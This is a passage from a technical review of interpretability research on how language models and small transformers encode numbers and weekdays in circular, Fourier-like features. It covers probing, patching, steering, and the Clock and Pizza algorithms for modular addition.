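The LSTM had more harmonic power at T = 10 than the transformer, but its Fisher discriminant was about a hundred times smaller. Its number embeddings were scattered far more in some directions than in others, and this scatter hid the periodic signal. The networks' different optimisers don't explain the gap, because a transformer trained with the LSTM's optimiser still had a Fisher discriminant of 72.

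The spikes in the raw counts presumably arise because people write round numbers more often. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles the counts' spectrum, and Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the LSTM's embeddings contain little information about numbers beyond how common they are.

Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised κ from chance to 85 for telling odd numbers from even ones and to 39 for identifying last digits. It also made the scatter within classes more uniform, as the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance across directions fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

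The transformer's κ was 85 at T = 10 but only 64 at T = 5, which correspond to accuracies of 87% and 71%. The lower score at T = 5 is surprising because a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. But a linear probe for T = 5 must put numbers ending in 3 and 8 in the same region, and these sit on opposite sides of a ring of period 10. This could explain the lower score if the ring of period 5 was weak.

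Larger models do better. In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, κ was above 98 for T = 2, 5 and 10. For T = 7, κ was at chance in Llama 3 8B but reached 84 in DeepSeek-V3. Fu and colleagues also probed numbers of up to six digits at their last token. They describe this as a harder test because the model must carry information between tokens, but the remainders for T = 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, which the last token always contains. The remainder for T = 7 also depends on the earlier tokens, and the probes failed to recover it.

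### Which parts of the text matter

Fu and colleagues tested what lets probes read digits from a transformer's embeddings by changing what the model could learn from its training text. Some changes limited how many numbers could appear together, some shortened the context, and others replaced the numbers. The spikes remained after every change, but the probe scores did not stay high under all of them.

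| Training condition | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Sequences of numbers taken from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random | about 0 |

The readable digits come from more than one source. A transformer whose context never contains two numbers still reaches 45, so the surrounding words must carry much of the information. When the numbers are swapped for numbers from other documents, they no longer match the words but still appear in a realistic order, and this order alone gives 29. Even a context of two tokens, where the model predicts each token from only the one before it, gives 41.

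Fu and colleagues then trained the original model and the one with random numbers on six- and nine-digit addition. The original learned much faster. They link this to its more readable digits, but the comparison can't isolate that cause, because random replacement also destroys everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, including their sizes.

### Addition as a source of readable digits

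Transformers trained from scratch only on addition can also develop embeddings from which probes can read digits. For T = 2, 5 and 10, κ was nearly perfect with numbers of up to nine digits but stayed near chance with sums of numbers below 1,000.

The difference comes from how the model splits numbers into tokens. A nine-digit number becomes three tokens of three digits each. If the matching tokens of the two numbers being added are 700 and 500, that token of the answer is 200, with 1 carried to the next, so the model has to add modulo 1,000. In the three-digit task, no answer exceeded 999, so the model never had to do this. Fu and colleagues checked this explanation with six-digit sums, changing only the tokens. The remainders were readable when the numbers were split into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers had a single token.

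Circular probes showed the same contrast, reading the last digit with 84% accuracy from the nine-digit model's embeddings and 11% from the three-digit model's. But one of the three-digit networks learned to answer sums it hadn't seen, even though linear probes failed on its embeddings. A network can therefore learn to add without making the last digit linearly readable in its embeddings.

The results also depend on the base. Training on six-digit sums in base 10 gave perfect probes for T = 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 gave them for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 the probes stayed at chance and the Fourier peaks fell at apparently arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues explain this by factorisation. A remainder after division by 15 is equivalent to the pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 5, so a network can split the problem in two. No such split exists for 16 because its only prime factor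 is 2.

This can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on addition modulo 113 also learn rings, and 113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to use. The base-16 network may also have learned rings at the frequencies where its peaks fell, and probes for a few small remainders would miss those rings.

### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A probe can read last digits from an embedding that doesn't arrange them in a circle. Suppose the ten digits have perpendicular directions, and every number points along the direction of its last digit. A linear probe and a circular probe will both read the digits perfectly, because a linear map can send ten perpendicular directions to any ten points, including points on a circle. But in the embedding itself, 3 is no closer to 4 than to 8. The spectrum would show the difference, with equal power at periods 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 and half as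 much at period 2.

A stricter test would leave out a whole digit, training the circular probe on numbers ending in every digit except 4 and then checking whether numbers ending in 4 land at 144°. They would if the embeddings arrange the digits in a ring, but if each digit has its own direction perpendicular to the others, they would land there only by chance. Levy and Geva held out individual numbers at random, so their probes were trained on many examples of every digit.

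A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read. Štefánik and colleagues looked for the earlier parts of long numbers in the vector at the last token of Llama 3.2 1B. Their sinusoidal probe recovered the part just before the last token with 99% accuracy. TunedLens, a general tool that translates internal vectors into predicted tokens, recovered far less, and its results alone would have suggested that most of the information was missing.

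Even when a probe can read the inputs to a sum, it may not be able to read the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applied probes to Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on arithmetic, at the point where the model is about to answer a + b. The probes correctly identified the last digit of a in 87.0% of cases and that of b in 98.1%, but the last digit of the sum in only 12.7%, where chance is 10%. Another way of fine-tuning the model raised the score for the sum to 84.8%. The test pairs were new but the individual numbers were not, so the high scores for a and b may partly reflect memorised numbers.

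A model may fail to output a correct answer that a probe can read from its embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to read the results of calculations from Llama 3.2 3B. When the model got a multiplication wrong, a probe in at least one layer still found the correct product in 26.3% of cases, and for division the figure was 94.4%. Counting a success in any layer inflates these figures, but the correct result was often present in a form that the model failed to turn into its answer. Levy and Geva found a related limit. When they used their probes to change a digit inside Llama 3 8B, the model gave exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time.

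## Interventions that test whether a network uses the circle

A probe can detect a circle that the rest of the network doesn't use. To test whether the network depends on the circle, a researcher has to change it partway through a run and see how the answer is affected. Deleting the circle's plane, or replacing its contents, can show that the network depends on the plane. To show that the network uses the angle, a researcher has to run a separate test that rotates points around the circle.

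### Deleting and replacing a plane

Let h be the internal vector at one layer and token position, and let Q be a matrix whose two columns are perpendicular unit vectors in the circle's plane. The part of h that lies in this plane is QQᵀh.

Ablation removes whatever distinguishes one prompt from another in that plane. If m is the average vector over all prompts, the researcher replaces h with

h − QQᵀ(h − m)

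and lets the run continue. Activation patching instead takes the plane's contents from a second prompt. If h₂ is the vector at the same place in that run, the researcher replaces h with

h + QQᵀ(h₂ − h).

Suppose the prompts are "Two days from Monday is" and "Two days from Thursday is". If the plane carries the starting day, the patch should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of Wednesday minus that of Saturday. A value of −2 means the network gives Saturday about seven times the probability of Wednesday. This measure detects partial effects that a count of changed answers would miss, but you can't determine from its average how often the answer changed.

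Mean ablation replaces each number's position on the circle with the average position. If the numbers are evenly spaced, that average is the circle's centre, where no number lies, so the network may fail simply because the vector is unfamiliar. Patching in another number's position avoids this problem.

An effect means little without something to compare it with. Four baselines are useful:

- Patching the whole vector gives a rough upper limit on what a patch at that layer and position can do.
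- Patching an equal number of principal components shows whether the circle does better than the directions that happen to vary most.
- Patching a random plane shows how much any disturbance matters. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a random plane contains on average only 1/2,048 of the squared difference between two vectors, so the change should be scaled up to match the one made in the circle's plane.
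- Fitting the circle to shuffled labels shows how much the fitting procedure can achieve on its own.

Deleting everything except the suspected mechanism is also a useful test. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B passed both tests. Switching them off made the model get most additions wrong, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the same layer only lowered its accuracy from 95% to 86%.

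### Testing the angle

A network could give each weekday an arbitrary spot in a plane, with later layers that identify the day from its spot. Deleting the plane would ruin the answers, and patching in Thursday's spot would make the network answer as if the question were about Thursday. Both results would show that the plane matters, even though the network makes no use of angles.

To test whether the network uses the angle, researchers can rotate every point by s steps, which is 2πks/p on a ring of frequency k for modulus p, and check whether every answer moves by s. If the days of the week were at arbitrary spots on the circle, this test would fail, because no single rotation would take every day to the next one. If the network uses several rings, they must all turn together, or they will encode different numbers. For example, adding 1 to a number turns a ring of period 10 by 36°, a ring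 of period 5 by 72° and a ring of period 2 by 180°.

A network that only responds to seven separate points can still pass a rotation test if the points are evenly spaced around the circle, because rotating by whole steps moves each day's point onto another day's. Researchers therefore also need to test positions between the days. If later layers calculate with the sine and cosine, the logits should change gradually as a point moves from Monday to Tuesday. If they respond to separate points, the output should hardly change near each day and switch quickly in between.

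### Weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B

Engels and colleagues asked language models which day comes one to seven days after each day of the week, and which month comes one to twelve months after each month. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 day questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would, even though it also represents days and months in circles.

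The researchers intervened at the token for the starting day or month. They reduced the vectors at that token to their first five principal components and fitted a circular probe to the result. They then moved the vector to the position of a different day or month on the probe's circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. They computed the new position from the label of the day or month rather than copying it from another run. Trying every alternative starting day or month gave 294 interventions on weekdays and 1,584 on months.

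In the early layers, this worked almost as well as patching the whole vector, and usually better than patching all five principal components. The comparison with the five-component patch isn't quite even, because that patch left the rest of the vector unchanged, which may have preserved traces of the original day. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

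Because there are only seven days, a linear map from five components can on average reproduce 83% of the variation of a circle with the days in scrambled order, if all five components distinguish the days. The whole-vector and five-component baselines don't show how well an intervention on such a circle would work.

Another of their experiments largely addresses this concern. Their sparse autoencoder had found a plane of weekdays in layer 8 of Mistral 7B without using the order of the days, and they fitted the circle within that plane. Two dimensions leave much less room to fit a false order. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle fitted to the principal components. The autoencoder's circle transferred better between layers. When the researchers applied both layer-8 circles to layer 6, the autoencoder's circle gave −2.32 and the other gave 0.029, which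 is almost no effect.

Engels and colleagues also tested positions that don't correspond to any day. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 radii, from the centre out to twice the usual distance, and recorded the highest-scoring answer for each position. They conclude that the model encodes the day in the angle.

The map supports the claim that the model uses the angle rather than the radius, but it doesn't show that the model does trigonometry. A network could produce the same wedges by taking the dot product of the position with a fixed direction for each answer and using the results as logits. Doubling the radius would then double all seven logits, so the same answer would still have the highest one.

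### Turning several circles at once

Feucht and colleagues came closer to the full rotation test. They fitted probes for the sine and cosine of the sum only on ordinary additions, then used those probes to reset the circles in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. Setting every circle to its angle for 6 should change the answer from July to June. In all these tasks, the model's probabilities moved towards the predicted answers.

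They had to enlarge the circles to ten times their usual radius to get this result, which they think suggests that the circles alone may not override the rest of the computation. Vectors that far from the center don't occur in ordinary runs, so the experiment can't show that circles of normal size determine the answer. The directions are still informative, because if the intervention merely disrupted the network, there would be no particular reason to expect June.

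Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only those two was a much smaller intervention, but its effect was equally specific. It moved probability from the correct month to the months on either side, as we would expect if the model had lost its period-2 signal and kept the others.

### Filtering waves out of GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest large experiment of this kind on addition in a language model, reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model reached 99.74% accuracy on unseen questions.

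They then filtered the output of every attention layer, every MLP layer or both. The filter replaces each output vector with the nearest vector whose contribution to the logits for 0 to 520 contains none of the unwanted waves. It therefore acts on waves across the candidate answers, not on a circle of input numbers. The cutoff between low and high frequencies was a period of 520/50 = 10.4, so the prominent periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 count as high frequencies. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after filtering.

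| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies (periods above 10.4) | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| High frequencies (periods up to 10.4) | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer while the attention layers mainly determine its remainders. The same filter does great damage in one kind of layer and little in the other, so the number of directions it deletes can't fully explain the effect. The MLP layers also seem to contribute to the remainders, since removing the high frequencies from both kinds of layer does far more damage than removing them from the attention layers alone.

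The model's errors are more informative than its accuracies. Without high frequencies in attention, it missed by less than 6, but almost any method of addition would fail this way. A set of logits with one sharp peak at the right answer contains every frequency equally, and with only the low ones left, the peak would stand just 6% above its neighbours. Removing the low frequencies instead would leave the right answer clearly on top. But when Zhou and colleagues removed them from the MLP layers, the model made errors of 10, 50 and 100 while still getting the last digit right, so the remaining signal evidently repeated every ten numbers.

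Another test kept only the wave of period 2 in all the layer outputs. The model's answer was then correctly odd or even in 99.59% of cases. These experiments show that the model needs particular waves, but they don't test how rotating a wave by a chosen angle changes the answer.

Zhou and colleagues also intervened on training. They trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, and it reached 94.44% accuracy. It showed no spikes at short periods, and its wrong answers tended to be off by one or two. The smaller GPT-2, trained the same way, reached 53.95%. But when they gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings, kept those fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100% with all five random seeds.

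Pretrained embeddings help a network learn addition, but they contain more than periodic waves. For example, they also reflect the sizes of numbers. Fu and colleagues, two of whom led the 2024 study, now list it among the studies that inferred too much from spikes in a spectrum. One could isolate the effect of the waves by removing only the waves from the pretrained embeddings before training the rest of the network.

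### Curved and straight paths

Patching moves a vector from one day to another in one step, while steering moves it gradually, usually in a straight line. On a ring of seven days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, far from any day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this with a path along the ring. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's layer-28 vectors for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answers through Tuesday and Wednesday, while moving in a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. They also measured how far the model's output probabilities differed from those it produces without intervention. For weekdays,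 the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

Researchers also worked backwards from the output, searching for internal vectors that would make the output probabilities change in the natural order. These vectors followed the fitted curve more closely than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for more general behaviours. In Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering was most effective where the activations lie on a strongly curved surface.

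The result of the weekday comparison is partly built in, because the fitted curve passes exactly through the average vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday and so must produce those answers along the way. A chain of straight segments joining the seven averages would also produce them. The choice of layer also matters, because Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to layer 18. The ring at layer 28 therefore represents answers the model has already worked out.

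Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the intervention to layer 2, at the weekday's own token. They fitted the same kind of curve, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and moved around it at constant speed. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They found the same pattern with the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues. At layer 28 the change was smoother, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the short, fairly direct route from there to the logits.

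They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the vector at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and stayed low when moving from each day towards or away from the centre of the circle. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL also showed a sevenfold pattern, though in GPT-2 XL it appeared mainly for movement round the circle.

Engels and colleagues claimed that the circle represents time continuously, because phrases like "very early on Monday" shift a day's vector towards the day before. Results from Gupta and colleagues weaken this claim. They reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but stating a clock time moved the day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

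An intervention showed more directly that this model did not rely on the ring to predict the hour. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the researchers rotated the day's vector along the ring, halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours. A change of equal length outside the ring's plane, along the line that separates late from early, moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the direction of the change.

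Sentences that are uncertain between two days also leave the gaps between days on the circle empty. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector stayed at one day's angle and moved towards the centre, instead of moving around the circle towards the other day. When the two days were equally likely, the average radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence named one day with certainty.

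Part of the sevenfold pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names, and the pattern shrinks but doesn't vanish when the researchers exclude those names. They also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the regions a model normally uses. Seven separate positions don't rule out arithmetic with angles, since a clock hand that moves only in whole hours can still be used to add. The evidence counts against the angles between days being meaningful, but it doesn't show how the model uses the seven angles for the days themselves.

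### Dormant pathways

A patch can change the answer exactly as expected even if the network doesn't normally use the patched plane. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

An invented example shows how this could happen with a circle. Suppose the internal vector consists of a working ring, a copy of that ring and a spare pair of coordinates. Later layers ignore the copy. They add twice the spare pair to the working ring and read the day from the total. The spare pair is always zero, so it would affect the total only if something changed it.

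Now take the plane that mixes the copy and the spare pair equally. Because of the copy, the days form a perfect ring in this plane. If Monday is at position a and Thursday at position b, patching the plane from Monday to Thursday adds (b − a)/2 to both the copy and the spare pair. Later layers then compute

a + 2 × (b − a)/2 = b,

and the network answers as if the day were Thursday. Turning the point through any angle also moves the answer by exactly the right amount, so even the rotation test gives a false positive. Ablation doesn't help. Setting the plane to its average leaves −a/2 in the spare pair, which cancels the working ring and destroys the answer.

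Patching the parts separately exposes the problem. Patching only the copy has no effect because later layers don't use it, and patching only the spare pair has no effect because it is zero in both runs. But patching the working ring succeeds by itself.

Engels and colleagues searched only among the leading principal components, which gives some protection because a direction in which the vectors hardly vary can't contribute much to those components. Feucht and colleagues found some of their subspaces with distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that patching it produces the desired answers. This method offers less protection because it can select any direction that produces those answers. Separate evidence from Fourier probes strengthens their case, since they fitted the probes to the sums without considering any effect on the output.

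Showing that later layers ignore part of a plane isn't enough to establish the objection. In the example, the principal components mix the working ring with its ignored copy, yet patching them changes the answer through the working ring. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, but ask for additional evidence that the patched subspace is the one the model uses.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

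To test whether a network follows a clock algorithm, a researcher needs a map from the network's internal vectors to the algorithm's variables, such as the angle of the hand. Most researchers use linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm.

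An intervention can succeed even if the network doesn't use a circle, when the researcher interprets its internal vectors with a lookup table. Suppose a network answers all 49 weekday questions correctly and has a different internal vector for each. The researcher can make a table that labels each vector with the position of a clock hand. To "turn the hand" by one day, the researcher finds a vector whose label is one day further on and inserts it. The network gives the predicted answer, but only because the inserted vector comes from another question it could already answer. The test would succeed just as easily if the table labelled the vectors with sums in base ten.

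Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this trivial success but requires assuming that the network encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy without that assumption.

Researchers can at least check whether a fitted circle predicts something outside the data used to fit it. They could fit the circle without any prompts about Wednesday, place a vector where the other six days imply Wednesday should be, and see whether the model answers as if the day were Wednesday. A lookup table built from the other six days could not predict that position, because it would have no entry for Wednesday. In a related test, Feucht and colleagues used probes fitted to additions to change the model's answers about months.

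## Two ways to add on the same circle: the Clock and Pizza algorithms

The Clock and Pizza algorithms start from the same circular embedding and differ only in the later layers. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two inputs together. The Pizza instead averages the two points and reads the direction of the midpoint, so it needs only addition and absolute values.

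### Adding the angles

Write w for 2πk/p, the angle between one number and the next. The embedding of a supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the embedding of b supplies cos(wb) and sin(wb). Two trigonometric identities turn these four values into a point at the sum of the angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Every term on the right multiplies part of one embedding by part of the other. A linear layer can't compute these products, but an attention head can, because it outputs a weighted sum of the vectors at the token positions, and the weights depend on the tokens. If the weight on the first number varies with cos(wb), and the vector at that position contains cos(wa), the output contains the product cos(wa) cos(wb).

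The last step is linear. The output matrix stores a fixed cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each candidate answer c, and multiplying by it gives the logit

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c.

With a single ring, a wrong answer's logit may be only slightly smaller than the correct answer's, so the network adds up the logits from several rings. If the five key frequencies of the modulo-113 network had equal strength, the correct answer would get a total of 5 and an answer 8 places too high would get 1.4.

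### The evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues worked out this algorithm by analyzing that modulo-113 network, starting from the logits. They multiplied the two matrices that map the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 logits. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the combined matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. Each wave corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations, so they next measured the activations along those ten directions.

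They found the angle-addition identities. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, for example, the two largest terms were

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

which is very nearly 44.1 cos(w(a + b)). In all ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

Individual neurons and attention heads also fit the account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Two of the four attention heads also approximately computed such a polynomial, while the other two mainly made the embeddings larger.

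The logits are a broader test, since there are 113³ of them, about 1.4 million. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with only five fitted strengths, explained 95% of their variance.

The researchers then used ablations to test whether the network depends on these parts:

- Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
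- Removing everything but the key frequencies from the logits cut the loss by 70%.
- Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's output halved the loss. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).
- Replacing the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.
- Keeping only the parts of those polynomials that form cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) cut the loss by 77%.

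These results are strong evidence that the network adds using waves at five frequencies. But if an ablation improves performance, the network's original output must have contained something that the formula lacks. Reducing a Pizza network's output to waves in a + b would also remove a flaw, so the last ablation can't show which algorithm the network uses. The products in the attention heads are more specific to the Clock.

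### Averaging the points

The Pizza algorithm begins with the midpoint of the two embeddings. Adding two cosines, or two sines, gives

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint of the points for a and b is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends only on how far apart the two numbers are. The midpoint's direction from the centre is half the sum of the two points' angles, or the opposite direction if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative.

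The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. On a clock dial, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both make 1. The midpoint of the first pair is at 15° and that of the second is at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into the slices that give the Pizza algorithm its name.

To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling also deals with the two sides of the line, since 15° and 195° become 30° and 390°, which are the same direction. It can do this without multiplying anything. For any angle t,

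cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t = (|cos t| − |sin t|)(|cos t| + |sin t|).

The last bracket always lies between 1 and 1.41, so |cos t| − |sin t| has the same sign as cos 2t and is never more than 0.17 away from it. If the midpoint has coordinates (x, y), then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)),

and the same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives the sine:

|x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin(w(a + b)).

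ReLU neurons can supply the absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output matrix then works as it does in the Clock, and the logit for c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by the length of the midpoint. The table takes two sums on a clock dial through both algorithms.

| Step | 10 + 3 = 1 | 10 + 4 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two numbers | 300° and 90° | 300° and 120° |
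| Clock: point for the sum | (0.87, 0.50), at 30° | (0.50, 0.87), at 60° |
| Clock: logit of the correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Clock: logits of its two neighbours | 0.87 and 0.87 | 0.87 and 0.87 |
| Pizza: midpoint | (0.25, 0.07), at 15° | (0, 0) |
| Pizza: point after doubling | (0.18, 0.09), at 27° | (0, 0) |
| Pizza: logit of the correct answer | 0.21 | 0 |
| Pizza: logits of its two neighbours | 0.18 and 0.17 | 0 and 0 |

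For 10 + 3, the Pizza algorithm's doubled angle is 27° instead of 30° because the formula is approximate, but 1 is still the nearest hour. For 10 + 4, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and every logit is zero. The same happens with 11 + 5, whose sum is 4. The dial has six opposite pairs, all with different sums but the same midpoint.

If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. At p = 59, the shortest midpoint is still 0.027 long, so a perfect Pizza with one ring would get every sum right. In a real network, though, noise can easily hide logits that small.

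### Doubling an angle with many neurons

Trained networks use many more than four neurons per ring. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one Pizza network without attention and found 44 hidden neurons used for its largest ring. The neurons' combined output closely followed a wave in twice the midpoint's angle, but a list of 44 weights doesn't explain why.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a simple rule behind such weights in one-layer transformers that they trained with constant attention on addition modulo 59. Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency and has two phases. The input phase φ sets the midpoint direction to which the neuron responds most strongly, and the output phase sets which answers it favours. In the network they studied most closely, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase.

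Apart from the length of the midpoint, each neuron then contributes

ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit for c. If the phases cover the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the area under this curve as φ makes a full turn. To find the area, write θ for w(a + b)/2 + φ. The ReLU is zero except when θ is between −90° and 90°, where it equals cos θ. The other factor becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which splits into a part with cos 2θ and a part with sin 2θ. The sine part cancels over the interval, which leaves

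cos(w(a + b − c)) ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

The layer therefore works like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle. The formula |cos t| − |sin t| is a rough estimate with only four rectangles. Its neurons point at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the cosines of twice these angles give the output weights 1, −1, 1 and −1.

In the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5% of its typical size, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also derived a guaranteed limit on this error from the weights alone, whereas earlier work had established what the MLP does only by trying every input. The limit was much looser, between 48% and 70%, but any value below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the layer.

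The neurons' phases, which they describe as roughly uniform, cover the whole circle but aren't evenly spaced. For one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were scattered at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would also be close to their average. The large number of neurons helps keep the error small.

The pattern was common but not universal. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starts, each neuron's main frequency was the same on its input and output sides. In 78 of those 100, doubling the input phase predicted the output phase well at every key frequency.

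### Model A and Model B

Zhong and colleagues discovered the Pizza algorithm by comparing their two modulo-59 networks, both one-layer transformers. Model B had ordinary attention, like the network in which Nanda's team found the Clock. In Model A, the attention weights were constant, so the attention layer could add the two embeddings but not multiply them.

Their first test uses gradients, which measure how much a logit changes when an embedding moves slightly. For a random sample of inputs a and b and candidate answers c, they computed the gradient of the logit for c with respect to the embedding of a and the embedding of b separately. The gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 100% if they always point the same way. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%.

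In a Pizza network, the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one by the same amount has the same effect. In an ideal Clock, the gradients with respect to the two embeddings point at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). Their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model B's 33% is well below a Pizza network's score and well above an ideal Clock's.

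Because Model A's attention is constant, its MLP receives little except the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients had to be almost symmetric whatever the model learned. The high symmetry score rules out the Clock for Model A, but any other method that starts from the sum would also score high.

The second test looks for the Pizza's characteristic weakness. It uses only the logits of correct answers, which in an ideal Pizza depend on the difference a − b and on nothing else. The distance irrelevance is

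(average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

An ideal Pizza scores 0, because pairs with the same difference all get the same logit. A score near 1 means knowing the difference barely helps predict the logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues associate scores up to about 0.4 with the Pizza and higher scores with the Clock, and they treat this measure as decisive for identifying a Pizza.

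The ratio also doesn't measure how much the correct-answer logits vary, only how closely their variation follows a − b. In an ideal Clock, every correct answer gets the same logit and the ratio is 0/0, so a real Clock's score depends entirely on its imperfections. If those imperfections followed a − b, even a very accurate Clock would get a low score.

### One circle at a time

Circle isolation is a more direct test. Zhong and colleagues kept only two principal components of the embedding matrix, which left a single circle, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. Model A's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%. Its accuracy depended on a − b, and at certain differences it got every sum wrong, as expected from the Pizza algorithm when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

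After isolation, Model B's correct logits unexpectedly varied with a + b, although the Clock formula gives every correct answer the same logit. The researchers suspect that the model adds the angles almost perfectly but that its final step is less exact when only one circle is left, which would give all pairs with the same sum the same wrong logit. They didn't test this explanation.

Keeping three circles raised Model A's accuracy to 91.4% and Model B's to 100%. Model A gains so much because each of its circles is weak for different pairs of numbers, the ones that sit nearly opposite each other. Those numbers differ by 26 or 33 on the circle with k = 17, by 10 or 49 on the circle with k = 3, and by 2 or 57 on the circle with k = 44. For a pair that differs by 2, the k = 44 circle contributes almost nothing, but the midpoint on the k = 3 circle has a length of 0.95.

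Isolating a circle also lets us compare the logits with the two formulas. For each of Model A's three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance across all 59³ logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

The 75% might suggest that the Clock formula is partly right, but the two formulas overlap so much that this figure means little. They share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)) and differ only in |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which averages 2/π. The squared correlation between them is

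(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² = 0.81.

The Clock formula would therefore fit a perfect Pizza at about 80%, and vice versa. Only a fit well above 80%, such as the 99% here, favours one formula over the other.

### The doubled ring

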